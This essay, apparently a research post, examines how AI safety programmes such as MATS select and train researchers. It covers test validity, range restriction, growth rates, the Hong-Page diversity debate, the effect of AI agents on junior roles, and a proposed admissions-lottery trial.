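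A field that depends on a few exceptional people could gain from a wider intake even while its average falls, as long as the others do no harm and don't take up too much of its mentors' time. An imperfect test ranks some outstanding applicants too low, and a wider intake includes more of them. Among applicants at least 2 SD above the mean in ability, about 46% would score in the top 10% on a test with a validity of 0.5, and about 77% in the top 30%. The extra people admitted, those who rank below the top 10% but within the top 30%, would still average 0.43 SD above the applicants' mean in ability.

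A programme can also change its applicant pool or its test. If it attracts twice as many equally able applicants and keeps its intake fixed, it admits the top 5% instead of the top 10%, which raises the average ability of those admitted by 0.15 SD. If it instead raises the test's validity from 0.5 to 0.6, the average rises by 0.18 SD. To triple its intake without lowering the average, it would need three times as many equally able applicants or a test validity of about 0.76.

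But more applicants can also make selection worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, says that reviewers have very little time for each applicant when a programme gets thousands of applications. If doubling the pool cut the validity from 0.5 to 0.4, those admitted would average 0.83 SD above the mean, slightly less than before.

### The dispute over growth

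*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by Ryan Kidd of MATS, argues for fast growth. Kidd thinks growth needn't make the average researcher worse, because most smart people aren't working on AI safety yet. In the calculation, this would mean the pool could grow along with the intake. Even if the average did fall, Kidd expects a larger field would achieve more in total. Moderators could hide poor posts if forums became overcrowded, and funders could slow growth as a last resort.

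The argument about total achievement works if a weak recruit merely contributes little, but it is weaker if some recruits make things worse. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* recalls helping to recruit people at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, this person left another job to make AI more capable at OpenAI. One case doesn't show how often recruiting backfires, and recruiters seldom find out because they spend little time with each person compared with the career that may follow.

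Another commenter raises "Eternal September", when newcomers join a community faster than they can absorb its culture and pass it on. The discussion mentions making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. If nobody left, the field would have to grow 33% a year to become ten times larger, and a quarter of its members would always have less than a year's experience. Hundredfold growth would require 78% a year, and 44% of members would be that new. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the field grew by 3000% from 2017 to 2025, which is a little over 50% a year. Nobody seems to have measured how long newcomers take to pick up the field's norms, so the safe rate of growth is unknown.

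Recruiting may also select for less critical people if the arguments used are weak, because more critical people are more likely to reject them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* points out that organisers who want recruits have less reason to check that their arguments are sound, and that many organisers aren't experts in AI.

The two sides also disagree about whether MATS participants have got better or worse. One critic of Kidd's essay says it is obvious that the median participant has got worse over several cohorts, and that half of participants can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replies that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, have consistently risen. MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection data, supports neither account, because mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four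 cohorts.

Stable ratings don't settle whether quality has fallen, because mentors may compare fellows with their current peers, and the mentors have changed. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. The two sides also mean different things by quality. Kidd accepts that mentors increasingly look for skill in carrying out research, while the critic cares more about whether people understand the danger they are supposed to be working on.

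### How well tests pick people

The calculation needs a realistic figure for validity, which is how well a hiring method predicts overall job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate it for common methods in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

| Method | Estimate from a 1998 review | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
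| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Much of the revision concerns range restriction. When a study covers only people with a narrow range of scores, it finds a weaker correlation than exists among all applicants, so reviewers adjust the figure upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers made large adjustments to studies of existing employees, when most of those studies needed little or no adjustment. Other psychologists object that the new estimates are adjusted too little.

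Employers can do better by combining methods. Combinations of up to five methods have an average validity of 0.47, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a careful process. But these figures describe ordinary jobs, and research performance may be harder to predict. Validity also varies between workplaces, and in about one in ten, the validity of a structured interview would be below 0.18.

A work sample asks applicants to do part of the job, such as finding the flaw in an experiment. This is closer to research than a puzzle is, but it favours people who already have training. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples are a poor fit for entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after being hired. A training programme that relied on work samples might reject the people it could help most.

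MATS provides rare evidence from within AI safety. Its analysis *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in. Among those admitted, however, the correlations between test scores and mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

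That conclusion is hasty because of range restriction. If a test correlated 0.5 with performance among all applicants and a programme admitted the top 10% of scorers, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.23. MATS also considered other qualities, so a fellow who got in despite a poor coding score was probably strong in some other way. That alone could push the correlation among fellows to zero or below, even if the test predicts performance well among all applicants.

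Other application data did somewhat better. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in three cohorts (correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51). The summary figure given there is less than 25%, but two of the three cohorts exceed it. Range restriction lowers these correlations, but each comes from fitting several predictors to fewer than 70 fellows, so part of the fit is chance. The ratings are also a rough measure of performance. Mentors scored four qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that each mentor formed one overall impression.

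For its summer 2026 programme, MATS also tried a test of research taste, the ability to judge which research directions are promising. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier as people they might take, compared with 12% in the bottom tier. The test predicted these rankings about as well as MATS's main score did. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), which makes them more useful in combination. For example, two uncorrelated tests with a validity of 0.3 each have a combined validity of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. However, the rankings reflect only whom mentors wanted, and nobody yet knows how those fellows will perform.

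The test also showed how AI can undermine selection. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and they averaged 64.2 points, about the same as the top tier's 64.4. Supervised tests would help, but they would measure people without tools they will use at work.

A reasoning or forecasting test is the most direct way to assess judgment. The one-hour Forecasting Proficiency Test predicts forecasting accuracy far better than most hiring tests predict job performance, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts good research. Once organisations hire on such a test, applicants will practise for it, and high scores may reflect preparation more than judgment.

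### Paid trials, references and mentors

Watching people do the work should reveal more than a test. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them or a strong reference from a trusted colleague. Some wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many people as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

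These are employers' opinions, and the interviews didn't compare how people hired in different ways later performed. A paid trial also excludes people who can't leave their jobs for a month. Someone may do well in a trial because of a helpful supervisor or an easy project, and the employer would then be mistaking an effect of the environment for ability.

Long selection processes also take up applicants' time. One unsuccessful applicant reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on forms for particular mentors (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). If 600 applicants each spent that long, the total would be about seven working years.

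References take less effort, but most are uninformative. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as independence and quality of communication. This could still fail if mentors base every rating on a single overall impression, as their ratings at MATS suggest they do. Relying on references also favours people who already know someone in the field.

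All of this is limited by how much time mentors have. The interviewees said that a shortage of senior researchers makes organisations hire only people who need little supervision. Yet early supervision seems to have lasting effects, judging by the German mathematics students who lost their professors. If a field triples its intake with the same number of mentors, each newcomer gets a third of the attention, so teaching gets worse as well as selection. Promoting junior people to mentor would spread the work, but they may pass on mistakes they haven't yet learned to notice.

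*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, and suggests that programmes share details of good applicants they turned down. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes joint recruitment and a shared list of people who have already passed a screening. Sharing would save effort and give some unlucky applicants another chance. But if every organisation relied on the same screening, a mistaken rejection would shut someone out of the whole field.

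### Predictions, replication and outside review

An organisation can also improve its conclusions without changing whom it hires. One way that takes little effort is to have researchers write down the probability of each result before they run an experiment, then score the predictions. These scores could show whose judgment to trust, since forecasting skill is fairly stable. Scoring may do less to improve anyone's judgment, since scores alone didn't seem to improve untrained forecasters in the tournaments. Researchers could also raise their scores by predicting only results they are already sure of, so someone else should choose the questions and set the deadlines.

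Replication tests the finding itself, but in Smaldino and McElreath's model some careless laboratories escaped it by luck. An organisation could choose at random which of its results to repeat, so that nobody knows in advance which work will be checked. But a second team that uses the same flawed measure will get the same wrong answer. Registered reports address a different problem, the temptation to hide negative results. The STOC 2027 rules are too new to judge.

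Outside review could catch assumptions that everyone in a field shares. Much AI safety research first appears on forums with no fixed standards of rigour, and critics say that fame and personality influence which work gets attention there. Readers took an article by Ford in Transformer, a publication about AI, as a criticism of the lack of independent review. But that criticism doesn't measure how many errors outsiders would find.

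Ordinary journal review may not solve the problem either, because journals prefer positive results and reviewers from other fields may miss technical errors. An organisation might do better to pay outsiders for each serious mistake they find, whatever the study's result.

### Whether narrow filters produce shared errors

If every programme looks for the same qualities, the people they admit may all make the same mistakes. Hong and Page (2004) make a famous argument of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either 20 of the highest scorers or 20 people at random, and they describe conditions under which the random group would do better.

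Their computer simulation works as follows:

1. The problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. The aim is to find a high value.
2. Each problem solver knows three jumps of different lengths, between 1 and 12 points. It makes a jump if that leads to a higher value and stops when none of its three jumps would help.
3. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped. The group finishes when nobody can improve on the current point.

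Ten solvers picked at random averaged 94.5 working together, while the ten best individuals averaged 92.6. The best individuals tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. However, there was little difference in ability to select for. In a typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 working alone and the worst averaged 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain this result. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is incorrect as stated, trivial once corrected and irrelevant to hiring. It allows unlimited copies of each solver, but an employer can't hire copies of an applicant. Thompson gives an example with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you roll the die 10,000 times and keep the 50 best solvers, you get 50 copies of the best one, which do no better than one copy. If you roll it 50 times and keep every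 solver, you almost certainly get all six, and the theorem assumes that all six together always find the answer.

Thompson also repeated the simulation with groups chosen to differ as much as possible. These groups did worse than the median random group, which casts doubt on the idea that diversity itself had produced the advantage. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises the theorem's assumptions and derives the opposite result, that ability beats diversity.

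Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but not its use as advice for real teams. They found that in nearly half of cases the members of the random group together knew all 12 possible jumps, so the group could try everything. Because the values on the circle are random, no jump is really better than another, so expertise doesn't help. When they added a regular pattern that made some jumps better than others, the best individuals usually won. Random groups had a slight advantage only when the group was large and the pattern required many different jumps.

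So the theorem gives AI safety no reason to hire at random, but shared errors are still a problem, especially in forecasting. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems.

A group of less accurate forecasters can produce a better average forecast if their errors are less correlated. Suppose 20 forecasters each have a typical error of 1, and any two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5. The typical error of their average forecast is √(0.5 + 0.5/20) = 0.72. If another 20 forecasters have errors that are 20% larger but correlate at only 0.2, the typical error of their average is 1.2 × √(0.2 + 0.8/20) = 0.59.

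An organisation can therefore keep high standards for technical work and still ask people with different training to make forecasts or criticise its plans. Letting programmes use different criteria also helps, because a single ranking for the whole field would lose that variety. At MATS, for example, mentors who study the inner workings of AI models give most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling AI systems value software engineering and social skills.

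### When AI systems do some of the research

The case for hiring more people weakens if AI can do much of their work. Interviewees told MATS that AI was raising the standard for junior researchers. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior ones often accept it and build on it. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with good research taste who can direct AI systems.

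AI agents make good judgment more valuable relative to the number of researchers. If one researcher directs ten agents, a poor choice of question wastes ten times as much work. Agents also change which skills employers should test. Being able to find an error in a plausible AI-written analysis may matter more than being able to write the analysis, and an employer learns little from a coding test that an AI system can pass.

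But the interviews record what 23 people expected in late 2025. When a reader asked how well an earlier report on hiring needs had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will match or beat the best human researchers by the end of 2027, a recruit who needs three years of training will be ready too late to do much of the research personally. Experienced recruits and short courses would then be the better investment. If they are wrong, a field that stops training juniors will have fewer senior people in the 2030s, and it is already short of them. Some investment in slow training is therefore reasonable in case the forecast is wrong.

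### A trial that programmes could run

A programme could find out whether it improves reasoning by adding a lottery to its normal admissions:

1. **Test everyone first.** All finalists take supervised tests of forecasting, bias and finding errors in research, without AI tools.
2. **Randomise near the cut-off.** The programme admits its strongest applicants as usual, and a lottery decides among those close to the cut-off.
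3. **Test both groups again.** Winners and losers take new tests when the programme ends and again a year later. The problems should be unlike any that the programme taught, and the markers shouldn't know who attended.
4. **Fix the analysis in advance.** The researchers register one main outcome before the lottery and compare people by the result of the draw, even if some winners drop out.

About 2,200 people applied for 120 places in the MATS programme of summer 2026. With similar numbers, a programme could admit the top 80 applicants and fill the other 40 places by lottery from the next 80. If its ranking has a validity of 0.5, the 40 lottery winners would average only about 0.04 SD less able than the 40 people it would otherwise have chosen. The gap would be even smaller if the ranking were less accurate. According to the analysis of MATS's data, fine distinctions among the top fifth are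 largely guesswork.

However, the study would need about 232 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the debiasing trials' average effect of 0.26 SD at the usual 5% significance level. This comes from the formula 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the effect size in SD. With 40 people in each group per cohort, a programme would need six cohorts, so several programmes would have to pool their cohorts and use the same tests.

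If scores on the first and later tests correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first test would cut the number of people needed by about half, to 118 per group. But people who lose the lottery may join a similar programme instead. If 30% of them did, and 10% of the winners dropped out, the difference between the groups would shrink to 60% of its full size, and the study would need about 645 people per group without the adjustment. The researchers should record what people who lose the lottery do next, and pay them to return for the later tests.

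The lottery would measure the programme's effect only on borderline applicants. Also testing a random sample of clearly rejected applicants would let the programme estimate how well selection works across the whole pool, which isn't possible with MATS's data. The programme could then use its own validity figure instead of the assumed 0.5 to work out what it would lose by admitting more people.
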